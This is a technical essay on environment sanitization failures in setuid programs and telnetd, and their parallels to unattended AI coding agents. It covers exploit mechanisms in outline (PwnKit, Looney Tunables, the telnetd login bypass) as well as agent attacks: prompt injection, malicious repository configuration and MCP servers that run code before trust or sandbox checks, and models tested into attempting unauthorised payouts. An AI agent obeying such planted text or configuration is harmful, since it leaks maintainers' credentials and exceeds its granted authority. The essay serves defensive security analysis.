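Environment sanitization has failed in four ways. The list of dangerous variables may be incomplete, or the code that applies it may be faulty. A program may lose the marker showing that it runs with borrowed authority, or never consult it. A program may also use an inherited value before the required check.

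### 1995: settings from the far end of a connection

Telnet is an old protocol for logging in to another computer. A server program, telnetd, accepts the connection and starts login, the program that prompts for a user name and password. In the early 1990s, an extension to the protocol let the person connecting send environment variables, such as their terminal type. Login therefore inherited settings from someone who had not yet proved who they were.

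In October 1995, Sam Hartman of MIT discovered that these settings could include the environment variables LD_LIBRARY_PATH and LD_PRELOAD. Anyone who could place a file on the machine, with or without an account, could make the login program load their own library and become root.

The loader should have ignored the variables, because login is a setuid program. But *Telnet vulnerability* (Hartman, 1995) explained that most loaders decided whether to trust them by comparing the real and effective user IDs. The system had started telnetd as root, so both of login's IDs were already root and the loader trusted the variables. The comparison worked when an ordinary user on the same machine started login, but here the less privileged user was connecting over the network, and neither ID represented them.

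The CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Advisory CA-95:14* (1995) listed the flaw in versions of FreeBSD, NetBSD, Digital's OSF/1, SGI's IRIX and several Linux distributions. The flaw was probably less than three years old at the time, since the standard for sending variables dates from 1993.

One of Hartman's stopgaps was for an administrator to give login the setgid bit and a new group of its own. This made login's real and effective group IDs differ, restoring the marker that the loader detects. It worked on many systems, but not on SGI's.

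The usual permanent fix was a denylist. Before starting login, telnetd deleted variables whose names matched a few known patterns. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about security flaws, also offered a small wrapper program that did the same. The wrapper's author revised it on each of the next two days, both times because of variables specific to Linux.

Hartman warned that his list of variables wasn't exhaustive. He reported that several people had already suggested letting only named variables through, but a general allowlist would have made the extension less useful because each operating system needed different variables.

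### 2010: a listed variable that the loader still obeyed

In October 2010, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy published two flaws in how glibc handled LD_AUDIT, an environment variable that names libraries to monitor the loader's work. Setuid programs were supposed to ignore LD_AUDIT, as Red Hat noted in its record of one of the flaws, and the variable was on glibc's list of those to delete. However, the loader deleted listed variables only after reading through the environment, and by then it had recorded which libraries LD_AUDIT named. The deletion protected any program that the setuid program started later, but not the setuid program itself.

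The loader restricted which libraries LD_AUDIT could name, but the restrictions had gaps. One involved $ORIGIN, a placeholder for the folder containing the running program. $ORIGIN lets programs find libraries stored next to them, according to CERT Coordination Center's *GNU C library dynamic linker expands $ORIGIN in setuid library search path* (2010). The loader filled in the placeholder even for setuid programs, and a user could make it point to a folder they controlled. Red Hat advised administrators to keep setuid programs and users' folders on separate file systems until they could install the fix.

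The other gap concerned libraries in the standard folders. glibc accepted these in LD_PRELOAD only if they had the setuid bit set, an exception that allowed for legitimate uses (Ormandy, 2010, *The GNU C library dynamic linker will dlopen arbitrary DSOs*). According to *CVE-2010-3856 glibc* (Matousek, 2010), the loader didn't properly check libraries named in LD_AUDIT. The loader had to load a library to find out whether it was a monitoring library, and loading could run code whose author never expected it to run with root privileges.

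Both flaws were at most about four years old, because glibc gained its auditing feature in 2006. Red Hat shipped a first update within three days of Ormandy's second advisory. Ubuntu's first fixes, according to its notice *USN-1009-2*, were incomplete and created a new problem for setuid programs whose built-in search path used such placeholders, although default installations were safe.

The fix still let privileged programs use LD_AUDIT, but only with libraries that had the setuid bit set. Glibc already made the same exception for another variable, and Felker criticised that exception the following year.

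### 2022: a deleted variable that came back

The program pkexec lets authorised users run commands as another user, much as sudo does. It is a setuid program owned by root, and every major Linux distribution installed it by default. Qualys' *PwnKit* (2022) describes a flaw in pkexec that let any local user become root.

In this case, the loader correctly removed the dangerous variables before pkexec's own code ran. But pkexec was written to expect at least one argument, since a program's first argument is normally its own name. If another program started it with an empty argument list, pkexec read and wrote past the end of that list, into the memory that held its environment variables. A user could exploit this to restore a variable that the loader had removed.

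The restored variable did harm because later code trusted it. When pkexec tried to convert text between character encodings, glibc used the variable to find a folder of conversion modules and loaded the user's code from there. The kernel had marked the process as privileged, but this part of glibc didn't check for that mark because it relied on the variable having been deleted earlier.

The case bears on the dispute between Felker and Solar Designer over whether a C library should delete dangerous variables. Deletion protects the program itself only as long as nothing changes the environment afterwards. Alpine Linux wasn't directly vulnerable because it uses musl. As ariadne.space's *CVE-2021-4034* (2022) explains, musl ignores variables that would make it load extra code into a setuid program, so putting one back has no effect. Ariadne Conill, who wrote the post, urged that glibc ignore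 them too.

The flaw had been in pkexec since its first version in May 2009, more than 12 years earlier. Schmidt (2022) pointed out on the Openwall mailing list that a 2013 blog post had mentioned part of the problem, apparently without its author realising the consequences.

The developers of pkexec fixed the program. Conill sent the Linux developers a patch that would stop any program from starting with an empty argument list, arguing that it was "ridiculous" to expect every program to defend itself against one. OpenBSD's kernel already blocked this, so the attack didn't work there.

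### 2023: a flaw in the cleaning code

Glibc reads GLIBC_TUNABLES, the environment variable that adjusts its internal workings, when a program starts. In a setuid program, the loader replaced the variable with a copy that omitted the dangerous settings. Qualys' *Looney Tunables* (2023) reports that a malformed value made the code process part of it twice and write past the end of the memory reserved for the copy. Qualys used this to become root on default installations of Fedora, Ubuntu and Debian.

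The vulnerability was in the code glibc used to clean the variable, so a program that ignored the variable altogether would have been safe. The faulty code came from an April 2021 change meant to correct this same cleaning in setuid programs. Debian had also copied the change into an older version of glibc, according to Debian's *CVE-2023-4911*, and so introduced the flaw into a release that would otherwise not have had it.

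The flaw lasted almost two and a half years. Qualys found it by hand, then tried two automated tools that feed a program large numbers of altered inputs. Given the names of the valid settings, both tools found it in less than a second. Probably nobody had tested the function this way, even though it runs with root privileges on text that any user can supply.

The immediate fix corrected the function. ALT Linux had already taken a more thorough approach by disabling the variable completely for setuid programs, as Solar Designer noted in *CVE-2023-4911*. Glibc's developers adopted that policy the next month.

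### The glibc hardening and a flaw found after its fix

The policy was part of a 19-patch series that Zanella proposed in November 2023. According to their titles, nine of the patches removed a feature, made privileged programs ignore a variable or added variables to the list. They added GLIBC_TUNABLES and the memory allocation settings to the list. They also made privileged programs ignore variables for measuring performance, debugging the loader and choosing when the loader connects a program to library functions. Another patch removed support for a system file that had loosened the rules so that administrators could debug setuid programs.

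Other patches made glibc reject malformed values and stop making the copy in which the overflow had occurred, which fixed the filter and reduced the work it did.

This approach had a precedent in *rtld* (2017), where Weimer made the loader ignore LD_LIBRARY_PATH completely in privileged programs. Until then, such programs could still use the variable to reorder the system's own library folders, a feature Weimer considered too useless to keep.

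The hardening kept the exceptions for specially marked LD_PRELOAD and LD_AUDIT libraries. For these, Zanella only added comments explaining why the code doesn't test for secure-execution mode when it reads the two variables.

One of the patches also fixed a vulnerability that glibc didn't announce until 18 months later. A static program contains the library code it needs, so it doesn't use the separate loader and has to handle the environment itself. Some static programs still load a library while they run, for example when they look up the address of another computer. A privileged static program should have ignored LD_LIBRARY_PATH when searching for that library. *The GNU C Library security advisories update for 2025-05-16* (O'Donell, 2025) reports that it might instead load an attacker's library. The kernel had marked the program correctly, but the code in static programs didn't check the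 marker before using the variable.

The flaw dated from 2017. Glibc's developers knew of no affected program when they published the advisory, though they couldn't rule out that some organisation had written one.

The late announcement mattered because distributions that keep an old version of glibc for years add only selected fixes to it, so they could miss this one. In a reply to O'Donell, Solar Designer (2025) reported that the standard glibc in Rocky Linux 9.5 still had the flaw in May 2025. An alternative package from Rocky's security group was safe because a separate patch had hardened the same code.

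Even a quick update to glibc wouldn't have fixed existing static programs, because each contains its own copy of the faulty code until someone rebuilds the program.

### 2026: telnetd again

GNU InetUtils is a collection of network programs used mainly by Debian and distributions based on it. Its telnetd had three problems with inherited variables, all of which became known in January and February 2026.

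The most serious failure involved USER, the variable in which a client sends the name of the account it wants. Telnetd inserted this value into the command that starts login, which let the client influence how login ran. Josefsson (2026) explained in *GNU InetUtils Security Advisory* that a specially written value made login skip its password check, so a stranger could log in as root over the network. Telnetd's filter missed this because it checked only the names of variables, and USER is an ordinary name.

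A change in March 2015 introduced the flaw, which lasted almost 11 years. The maintainers had a patch the day after they received the report, and Josefsson extended it to check every value that telnetd inserts into the command, including the name of the remote computer. A week later, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded that attackers were already exploiting the flaw, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-24061* (2026).

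In February, the security researcher Ron Ben Yizhak reported another way to exploit telnetd. Version 2.40 of util-linux, which supplies login on many systems, had added a feature that reads credentials from a folder named in an environment variable. Telnetd's list didn't include that variable, so a user with an ordinary account on the machine could gain more privileges, as Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-28372* (2026) describes.

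The maintainers responded by deleting that one variable. Ben Yizhak (2026), in *Re: Telnetd Vulnerability Report*, objected that the underlying problem would remain as long as unauthenticated clients could set variables for telnetd and the programs it starts. He argued that a client's variables should take effect only after login and in the user's own session.

Justin Swartz then found that the flaw from 1995 had returned. In the same thread, Swartz (2026) explained that AT_SECURE is still zero when telnetd starts login, so telnetd's own list of dangerous variables was the only protection. That list dated from October 1995 and had four entries. When proposing a replacement, Swartz noted that the old list omitted many of the dangerous variables that newer versions of glibc recognise.

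Other projects had solved this long before. Solar Designer found that NetKit, another set of network tools for Linux, already allowed only five named variables in a version whose last recorded change was in July 2000. Its source code still contained the old denylist, disabled and labelled "insecure version". NetBSD's telnetd also used an allowlist.

InetUtils 2.8, released in April 2026, went further by making its telnetd ignore every variable the client sends unless an administrator has named it in advance, according to the release notes in Coopersmith (2026), *inetutils-2.8 released with 2 CVE fixes*.

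One of Swartz's drafts of the fix restricted what clients could send and also cleared almost everything that telnetd had inherited from the service that starts it. Solar Designer objected that the service's settings came from the administrator and were supposed to be trusted. An administrator might, for instance, use LD_PRELOAD to give telnetd a more secure memory allocator. Swartz left those settings alone in the next draft. A filter that checks only a variable's name therefore can't distinguish a stranger's use of LD_PRELOAD as an attack from an administrator's use of it as a safeguard.

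### Sorting the failures and maintaining the lists

The table sorts the flaws by the main failure in each case. The identifiers come from CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that began in 1999, so the identifier for the 1995 flaw contains a later year.

| Flaw | Identifier | Main failure | How long it existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loader variables sent to telnetd, 1995 | CVE-1999-0073 | Marker lost | Probably under 3 years |
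| LD_AUDIT in glibc, 2010 | CVE-2010-3847, CVE-2010-3856 | Input used before the check | At most about 4 years |
| PwnKit, 2022 | CVE-2021-4034 | Marker not consulted | More than 12 years |
| Looney Tunables, 2023 | CVE-2023-4911 | Faulty filter | About 2½ years |
| Static setuid programs, 2025 | CVE-2025-4802 | Marker not consulted | About 6 years until the fix |
| USER in telnetd, 2026 | CVE-2026-24061 | Input used before the check | Almost 11 years |
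| Login's credentials folder, 2026 | CVE-2026-28372 | Incomplete list | About 2 years |

Some cases involve more than one kind of failure. PwnKit also needed a programming error in pkexec, and the 2010 flaws depended on gaps in the loader's restrictions. The seven cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they can't show how common each kind is. A longer list would have prevented only some of them. LD_AUDIT was already on glibc's list in 2010, as was the variable that PwnKit reintroduced.

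When a program depends on a denylist, its maintainers have to keep up with every program that will receive the environment. Telnetd's list became less complete in 2024 when util-linux developers added a feature to login, even though telnetd itself hadn't changed. They had no obvious reason to check what a telnet server in another project filtered. Glibc's developers are in a better position because they create many of the variables and maintain the list, but they still had to add several in 2023.

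The hardening of 2023 suggests that disabling a feature in privileged programs is easier to sustain than filtering it. A filter has to distinguish safe settings from dangerous ones correctly in every future version, which is unnecessary if the program ignores the variable. Some legitimate uses stop working, such as tuning a setuid program's memory allocation, but that seems a small loss for programs that run briefly and with root's authority.

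An allowlist would have blocked the credentials variable even if nobody had heard of it. But it wouldn't necessarily have stopped the attack through USER, because both NetKit's list and Swartz's proposed list allow that variable. Telnetd also had to check the value of USER before using it.

Either kind of list also works only if the filter runs. In 2009, telnetd in FreeBSD 7 accepted even LD_PRELOAD from clients, because changes to how the operating system handled environment variables had disabled telnetd's filter. Sending a forbidden variable and checking whether it reached login's environment would have revealed the problem, but reviewing the list would not have.

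## Where the comparison with setuid programs holds and where it fails

The Unix rule for setuid programs suggests an argument about the nightly review:

1. If a program has more authority than the people who shaped its surroundings, those surroundings must not configure it.
2. An unattended agent that holds a repository token and works on a stranger's files is such a program.
3. It should therefore discard the configuration it inherits.

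*Secure Programming HOWTO* (Wheeler, 2015) applies one set of guidelines to setuid programs, network servers and viewers of remote files, because all of them take input from a source whose access rights differ from their own. *Writing Safe Setuid Programs* (Bishop, 1997) counts open files, the root directory and network information as part of a program's environment, along with environment variables. A project folder fits that broad definition. Datadog Security Labs found that a trusted project's environment settings could change which program Claude Code itself ran for its routine checks, before the model had responded.

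The claim about the agent is also true of many real jobs. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes coding agents that can read and write files, execute code and send network requests on a machine that holds passwords and keys. A stranger who can only propose a change has far less authority. But the description covers agents that a user starts as well as agents that a pipeline starts, so the argument applies equally to a supervised run at the developer's desk. It fails for an unattended nightly job on a private repository if everyone who can write to the files could already do whatever the job's token allows.

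The conclusion is also too broad, because the argument only justifies discarding what the stranger supplied. Inherited configuration includes the maintainers' own settings, and the maintainers have at least as much authority as the agent they set up.

### The confused deputy

Setuid programs and agents share a weakness that *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes through an almost true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare let a compiler, a program that translates source code, write to files in its home folder so that it could record statistics about its own use. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

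The obvious repairs didn't work. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to other folders, because users had good reasons to send output there. A check for the billing file's name would have protected only that file and needed an update for each new one. Hardy concluded that the real problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the user and some from the company, but no way to indicate which it meant to use when it opened a file.

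The nightly agent is in a similar position because it holds the maintainers' token and reads text from both the maintainers and the stranger. The token lets the agent post a comment whether the maintainers wanted it or the stranger's text prompted it.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) found this weakness in three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. Each limits which tools a model can call, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are authorised. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. A separate checking program refused the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list. It also refused all 29 unauthorised attempts by an AI attacker that could see why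 each earlier attempt had failed.

Mellafe Zuvic argues that this list has to come from outside anything the model reads or writes, because otherwise the text that corrupts the call could corrupt the list too. The kernel's AT_SECURE flag is similarly reliable because the user under suspicion can't change it.

Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. (Linux uses the same word for separate pieces of root's power.) The user would hand the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use only that one for debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not hand over a capability for it. *The Confused Deputy*, a UT Austin lecture, shows a Unix version in which a separate launcher opens the debugging file and passes it to the compiler already open.

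An agent can receive narrow authority in the same way, such as a token that can only comment on one pull request. This can stop the agent from sending data to an unauthorised destination. But *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that ignores both the content and quantity of the data cannot prevent a leak through a destination that is authorised and visible to outsiders. A comment on a public pull request is such a destination, so narrow authority would have protected Tymshare's billing file but only partly protects the nightly review.

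### Suspect callers and suspect folders

The potential attacker of a setuid program is the person who starts it, whereas an agent's caller is usually trusted and the potential attacker is whoever created the folder or wrote the text the agent reads.

Bishop contrasted a setuid process, which starts in the user's environment, with a process that root starts, which begins in root's environment. A nightly job that the maintainers scheduled is more like root's process in this respect. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes authenticated sources, such as a logged-in user, from unauthenticated ones, such as external files and web pages.

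A harness that applied the setuid rule literally would discard the maintainers' restrictions along with the stranger's hooks. It has to decide which settings to keep based on who wrote them, which is difficult. Telnetd's developers faced this problem because the same variable could come from an attacker or a careful administrator.

Claude Code handles some settings according to who wrote them and others according to what they do. According to Anthropic, it normally treats a project's local settings file as the user's own, but treats the file as the repository's if version control tracks it. It applies a project's rules for allowing tool calls only after someone has trusted that folder. Rules that refuse a call or require a prompt take effect without that trust, because they can only restrict the agent. This seems a sensible refinement of the Unix approach, since a stranger who makes the agent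 more cautious can gain little beyond causing the job to fail.

But a trusted caller can still have unsafe settings. Bishop thought the difference between the two kinds of process mattered less in practice than in theory, because programmers also have to guard against a badly configured root environment. An overly broad approval that a maintainer saved weeks ago and forgot is the same kind of problem.

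### More authority or less review

The setuid bit marks a gain in authority, but an agent gains no authority when its developer leaves the keyboard. Its token still permits the same actions, and the only loss is human review, which was often weak to begin with.

These two changes call for different responses. Discarding a stranger's configuration addresses the gap in authority between the stranger and the agent, which exists whether or not a human is watching. But it doesn't replace a person who might refuse a tool call. When that person is absent, the harness needs different rules for the agent's actions.

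Whether someone is watching affects input rules in one way, because a person who is present can grant exceptions. A setuid program would gain nothing by asking the user whether to obey LD_PRELOAD, since the user is the suspected attacker. An agent's user isn't, so a harness can sensibly ask whether to trust a folder. When nobody is there to answer, the harness has to rely on an earlier answer or assume one, and the gap in authority is a good reason to assume "no" for a stranger's folder.

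### How a harness detects that nobody is there

The kernel determines from its own records whether a program is running with borrowed authority. A harness has no such record of whether a person is present, so it has to rely on signs such as the option it was started with or a connection to a terminal, and a terminal can stay open after the person has left.

Even when nobody is available to ask, the result can depend on which feature starts the run. In a folder nobody has trusted, a headless run of Claude Code goes ahead. But Anthropic explains that if a script starts a background session there, the command stops with an error because no dialog can appear.

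It is often easier to tell what an agent is allowed to do and who wrote its input than whether a human is watching. The maintainers know which credentials they gave the job, and the hosting platform records which account opened the pull request. A rule based on those facts would also keep working if the developer's connection dropped halfway through.

### Configuration and data

An allowlist like sudo's works because every environment variable has a name and someone can decide in advance which names matter.

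Instructions in prose have no names for a filter to match. A filter could look for suspicious phrases, but David C (2025) points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that attackers can reword them endlessly. The same words can also be harmless or harmful depending on the context. Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a file, which might be part of a clean-up the user requested or an attempt to destroy data. An allowlist wouldn't help either, because the agent's job is to read text that nobody has seen before.

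David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters text into a web form and the site's database executes it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by passing the text to the database separately from the command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection.

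Models differ greatly in how easily text misleads them. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a test of 27 models in which an attacker's request appeared as a necessary step in the user's task. Cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in about 60 percent of trials on average, and flagship models in about 19 percent. One flagship model never attempted it, although untested wording could still mislead it. A stronger model is therefore a safeguard, but maintainers can't rely on it in the way a setuid program relies on a deleted variable.

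The more basic difference is that a setuid program can ignore an unwanted environment variable and still do its whole job. An agent reviewing the stranger's files can refuse to use them as configuration, but it still has to read them as data.

Claude Code already makes this distinction for additional folders. Anthropic explains that adding a folder to a session lets the agent read and edit its files but doesn't load most of its configuration. Maintainers could therefore start the review in their own folder and add the stranger's code as an additional folder, so the stranger's hooks wouldn't load. But the agent could still open the stranger's project instructions file while reading the code, and the model would then see the same sentences. Not loading the file as configuration only prevents the harness from presenting those sentences as instructions to follow.

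### Cron

Cron, a Unix program that starts commands at set times, is a closer precedent for unattended work than setuid. According to *crontab(5)*, each user can have a schedule file, and its commands run with that user's authority. Cron sets a few variables, including the shell, user name and home folder, and in Paul Vixie's widely used version the owner can set others in the schedule file. Cron emails the output to the owner, who can review it afterwards.

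A cron job doesn't inherit the settings of its owner's login session because it starts without one, so someone has to state in advance what it needs. The owner gains no authority from cron, so this isn't a defence against the owner. By default, cron requires that only the owner can write to the schedule file. A nightly agent could likewise use configuration that its maintainers wrote for the job and that a stranger can't edit.

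Mabee (1986) complained on a Unix standards newsgroup that some programs misbehaved under cron because environment settings were missing, and that the time zone was likely to revert to US Eastern time. He still proposed that the kernel clear the environment of every setuid program, partly because developers would then have to test their programs without those settings.

But cron controls only what a command starts with. If the maintainers scheduled a script that ran the stranger's tests, cron would start it with all the maintainers' authority.

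### GitHub's rule for forks

GitHub Actions, GitHub's automated workflow service, limits the access it gives to strangers' code. Outside contributors usually work in a fork, their own copy of the repository, and propose changes from there. Under the ordinary pull_request trigger, GitHub runs the workflow file from the proposed change, so a stranger may have written it. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that such a run therefore gets a read-only token and none of the repository's other secrets.

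Some jobs, such as labeling a pull request, need more authority. For these, GitHub offers the pull_request_target trigger, which supplies the secrets and a more powerful token but takes the workflow from the repository's own default branch. Configuration in a stranger's pull request therefore runs only with limited authority.

If a workflow with the secrets downloads the fork's code and runs its tests, the stranger's code can use those secrets. GitHub says this mistake has caused several supply-chain compromises, in which attackers tamper with software that others depend on.

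GitHub has tightened the exception repeatedly. A pull request can target any branch, and the workflow used to come from that branch, so an old, vulnerable version could still run after the maintainers had fixed the default branch. GitHub announced in *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) that from December 8, 2025 the workflow would always come from the default branch. It also scheduled a default block on the trigger for December 2, 2026, covering public repositories without their own policy. By default, runs started by the trigger can read the default branch's shared cache but not write to it, so a stranger can't leave something there for a later, trusted run to use.

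These rules don't depend on whether anyone is watching. Workflows normally run unattended, and GitHub gives more authority to those that only collaborators can trigger. David C takes a similar principle from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's.

For the nightly review, the fork rule is safe but inconvenient. The agent can't post its review with a read-only token, and it can't run at all if its model key is one of the withheld secrets. Maintainers therefore have a reason to use pull_request_target. GitHub considers that safe if the workflow inspects the fork's code as data and never executes it. That condition is enough for a simple labelling script, but an agent can follow instructions in code it only reads.

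GitHub suggests separating the steps that handle a stranger's code from those that need secrets. One job could run the tests without secrets, and a second could run the agent on the results, with access to its model but no repository token. An ordinary program could then post the agent's text as a comment. The stranger could still mislead the review or get the agent to reveal anything it can read, possibly including the model key, but couldn't use the agent to change the repository.

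## Security flaws caused by differences between interactive and headless modes

GitHub's fork rule depends on who wrote the code and applies whether or not anyone is watching. But coding agents often vary their rules depending on how someone starts them. A mode divergence is a difference between the rules a program enforces in different modes.

Some differences are deliberate and documented, such as the looser input rules and stricter action rules of Claude Code's headless mode, so maintainers can plan for them, while others are accidental. In February 2026, a change to Gemini CLI made the program treat --yolo, its automatic-approval option, as a sign that nobody was present. Developers who used the option at a terminal got a headless run instead of an interactive session. NTaylorMullen (2026) undid this the next day in *fix(core): ensure --yolo does not force headless mode*, because the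 option is "an approval mode, not an environment indicator".

A deliberate difference between interactive and headless modes can still be unsafe. Gemini CLI's developers intended headless runs to trust every folder, and Google later gave the resulting vulnerability the highest possible severity score.

### How a difference becomes a gap

A security flaw can arise when a check exists only as a dialog. A headless run can't show the dialog, so the harness's developers have to decide what happens instead. Stopping the run would break existing scripts, which makes it tempting to let the run continue as if a user had approved.

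A harness may also enforce a rule in only one mode. If it checks the list of permitted commands while deciding whether to show a prompt, a mode that never prompts may skip that check.

A security flaw can also arise when a harness reads a project's settings before determining whether to trust the project, because those settings can then influence the decision. Harnesses read configuration early because it controls how they start. This flaw can occur in either interactive or headless mode.

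Testing may not reveal the problem. Developers who use the interactive version every day would probably notice a missing trust dialog, but nobody expects to see one in a build pipeline. If the automated tests also cover only the interactive path, a flaw in headless mode can go unnoticed for a long time. Tests of headless mode help only if they check for the right result. Gemini CLI's developers had a headless test that passed when the program trusted the folder automatically.

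### Automatic trust in Gemini CLI

According to Gemini CLI's *Headless mode reference*, the tool enters headless mode when it has no terminal or when the user supplies a question on the command line. A run can therefore be headless even when a developer is at the keyboard.

In February 2026, some of these commands still failed with trust errors in untrusted folders. In *fix(core): improve headless mode detection for flags and query args*, galz10 (2026) treated the errors as a bug and widened the set of runs that counted as headless, so that these runs would "correctly bypass folder trust prompts".

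Google's automated code reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, first suggested only removing some duplicated code from this change. When the developers copied the change into a preview release, the reviewer called it a "critical security bypass", as Gemini CLI's *fix(patch)* (2026) records. The developers merged the copy the same day without replying to the warning there.

The warning came ten weeks before Google's advisory, but heeding the warning would not have fixed the flaw. The reviewer objected mainly that a user's own command-line options could now switch off the trust check, and it recommended relying on firm signs of an automated environment instead. A build pipeline provides those signs, so Gemini CLI would still have trusted every folder there.

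Google published the advisory on April 24, 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, headless runs had automatically trusted the folder they worked in and loaded its configuration and environment variables. If the folder held a stranger's files, malicious variables could make the machine run the stranger's code. Google gave an example almost identical to the nightly pull request review.

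The flaw's severity score was 10.0 out of 10. An attacker could exploit it over the network without an account on the target system or any action by the victim. The absence of a person raised the score, because an attack that needs someone to click or open something rates lower.

A sandbox would not have contained the attack. Novee Security, whose researcher Elad Meged was one of two people credited with reporting the problem, wrote that the code ran "before the agent's sandbox even initialized" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). The model's resistance to prompt injection made no difference either, since the attack didn't depend on anything the model read.

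The same advisory covered a flaw in the action rules. A user could give Gemini CLI an allowlist of shell commands, but in --yolo mode the harness ignored the list's details, so allowing one harmless command in effect allowed every command. Google had recommended a strict allowlist for pipelines that sort bug reports from the public, so maintainers who combined that advice with --yolo had much less protection than they thought. An attacker did need prompt injection to exploit this flaw, because the model had to request the harmful command.

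### What the fixes changed and what they broke

Version 0.39.1 made headless mode follow the interactive rule, so someone has to trust a folder explicitly before its configuration loads. It also made the harness apply the allowlist in --yolo mode.

Both fixes broke existing workflows. Pipelines that relied on automatic trust stopped loading their project's settings until a maintainer updated them. Google also warned that workflows that had depended on the ignored allowlist "may fail silently". A job might finish without running a command that its list had never permitted. According to Gemini CLI's current documentation, a headless run in an untrusted folder now stops with an error if the Folder Trust feature is on, which maintainers can notice more easily than missing work.

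However, the same documentation describes Folder Trust as off by default. Users who never turned it on may therefore get neither the dialog nor the error, in which case applying the same rule to both modes doesn't help them.

Maintainers can restore the old behaviour by setting an environment variable in their workflow, which is reasonable if only trusted colleagues propose changes to the repository. If the workflow handles material from strangers, Gemini CLI's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* recommends hardening it before setting the variable. This involves narrowing token permissions, allowing only a short list of tools and, preferably, having a maintainer start reviews by hand and not running them on forks.

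If the nightly job downloads a stranger's pull request into its working folder, the trust variable lets the stranger's configuration load again. A short list of allowed tools doesn't prevent this, because a project's MCP servers start without a tool call. Narrow permissions limit the damage, but only the advice about triggers keeps the stranger's configuration out of the run. The fix is an improvement because someone now has to decide to grant trust, but one line in a workflow file grants it for every future pull request the job handles.

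Google continued to correct the trust check for months. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists an August fix that enforced workspace trust in the component that runs Gemini CLI as a server, to prevent code execution. Another August fix made the trust check "fail-closed", meaning that uncertainty leads to refusal. In October, the developers corrected how headless mode passes on the harness's trust decision. The notes are too brief to show how serious these problems were, but they show that a harness can have more than two modes, each of which needs the check.

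### TrustFall

On May 7, 2026, two weeks after Google's advisory, the security company Adversa AI published *TrustFall*, Utevsky's comparison of four command-line coding agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. *TrustFall* found that all four could start a project's own MCP servers as soon as a developer accepted the folder-trust prompt. All four preselected "yes", so pressing Enter once was enough. The servers then ran outside any sandbox, with the developer's full access to files and credentials.

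The dialogs gave developers different amounts of information. Gemini CLI listed the servers by name, and Cursor CLI displayed a general warning about MCP servers. In Claude Code and Copilot CLI, developers saw only a question about whether to trust the folder. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog had included a warning that a project's servers could execute code and an option to trust the folder with the servers turned off.

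Claude Code normally asks users to approve a project's MCP servers separately, but Utevsky found that the project's own settings could approve them in advance. By contrast, if a project tried to switch off permission checks, Claude Code showed a red warning with the exit option preselected. Utevsky considers this backwards because a malicious server runs immediately, whereas an agent without permission checks still has to decide to do something harmful.

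The pipeline variant needed no keypress. Anthropic's official component for GitHub workflows starts Claude Code without a terminal, so no trust dialog appeared, and the component automatically enabled the project's servers. A pull request that defined a malicious server could therefore run code on the build machine and read the credentials there. Utevsky demonstrated this in a repository that Adversa controlled, using a planted secret.

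How much a real attacker would gain depends on the job's secrets and permissions. GitHub's default rule for forks limits the damage, but the danger is much greater when a workflow's maintainers have chosen a more powerful trigger so that the agent can post its review.

Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. It argued that accepting the trust dialog means consenting to everything in the project's configuration, so code that runs afterwards doesn't cross a security boundary. It also defended treating the two settings differently, describing the red warning as an extra layer of defence. Utevsky accepted that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argued that developers can't give informed consent to something the dialog doesn't mention.

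Adversa sent no separate reports to Google, Cursor or GitHub, so there are no replies from them to compare with Anthropic's. It compared their products only after Anthropic replied, and by then it regarded the behaviour as an industry-wide convention rather than a single vendor's bug.

Anthropic's argument is stronger for the developer at the desk, who at least saw a question and answered it, than for the nightly pipeline, where nobody did. Setting up the workflow could plausibly count as the maintainers' consent for files they control, but much less plausibly for a pull request that a stranger writes a month later.

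Google classified headless runs that trust any folder as a critical vulnerability in Gemini CLI, while Anthropic's documentation describes very similar behaviour as how Claude Code works. Maintainers who read the documentation carefully get a warning that Gemini CLI's users may not have had, but it doesn't protect those who haven't read it. Anthropic plans to make bare mode the default for headless runs, which suggests that the company also sees the current default as too loose.

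Closing the trust gap doesn't by itself make a pipeline safe. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers showed attacks on the workflows that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran in their own GitHub repositories. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that text in a GitHub issue could lead Claude Code to run an attacker's code and expose credentials, and that Anthropic needed several patches to fix the flaw. The attacker didn't need to supply any configuration.

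### Settings that decided whether to trust themselves

In some other flaws, the developer was present but never saw the trust dialog. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) describes one such flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2026-33068, which became public in March 2026. Claude Code set its permission mode from several settings files, including one in the repository, before it determined whether to show the dialog. A malicious repository could select the mode that bypasses permission checks, and Claude Code would then skip the dialog as well.

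So the repository influenced the decision about whether to trust it. NIST, the US standards agency, lists the flaw under "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision". It scored 7.7 out of 10 on a newer version of the scale used for Gemini CLI, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.53.

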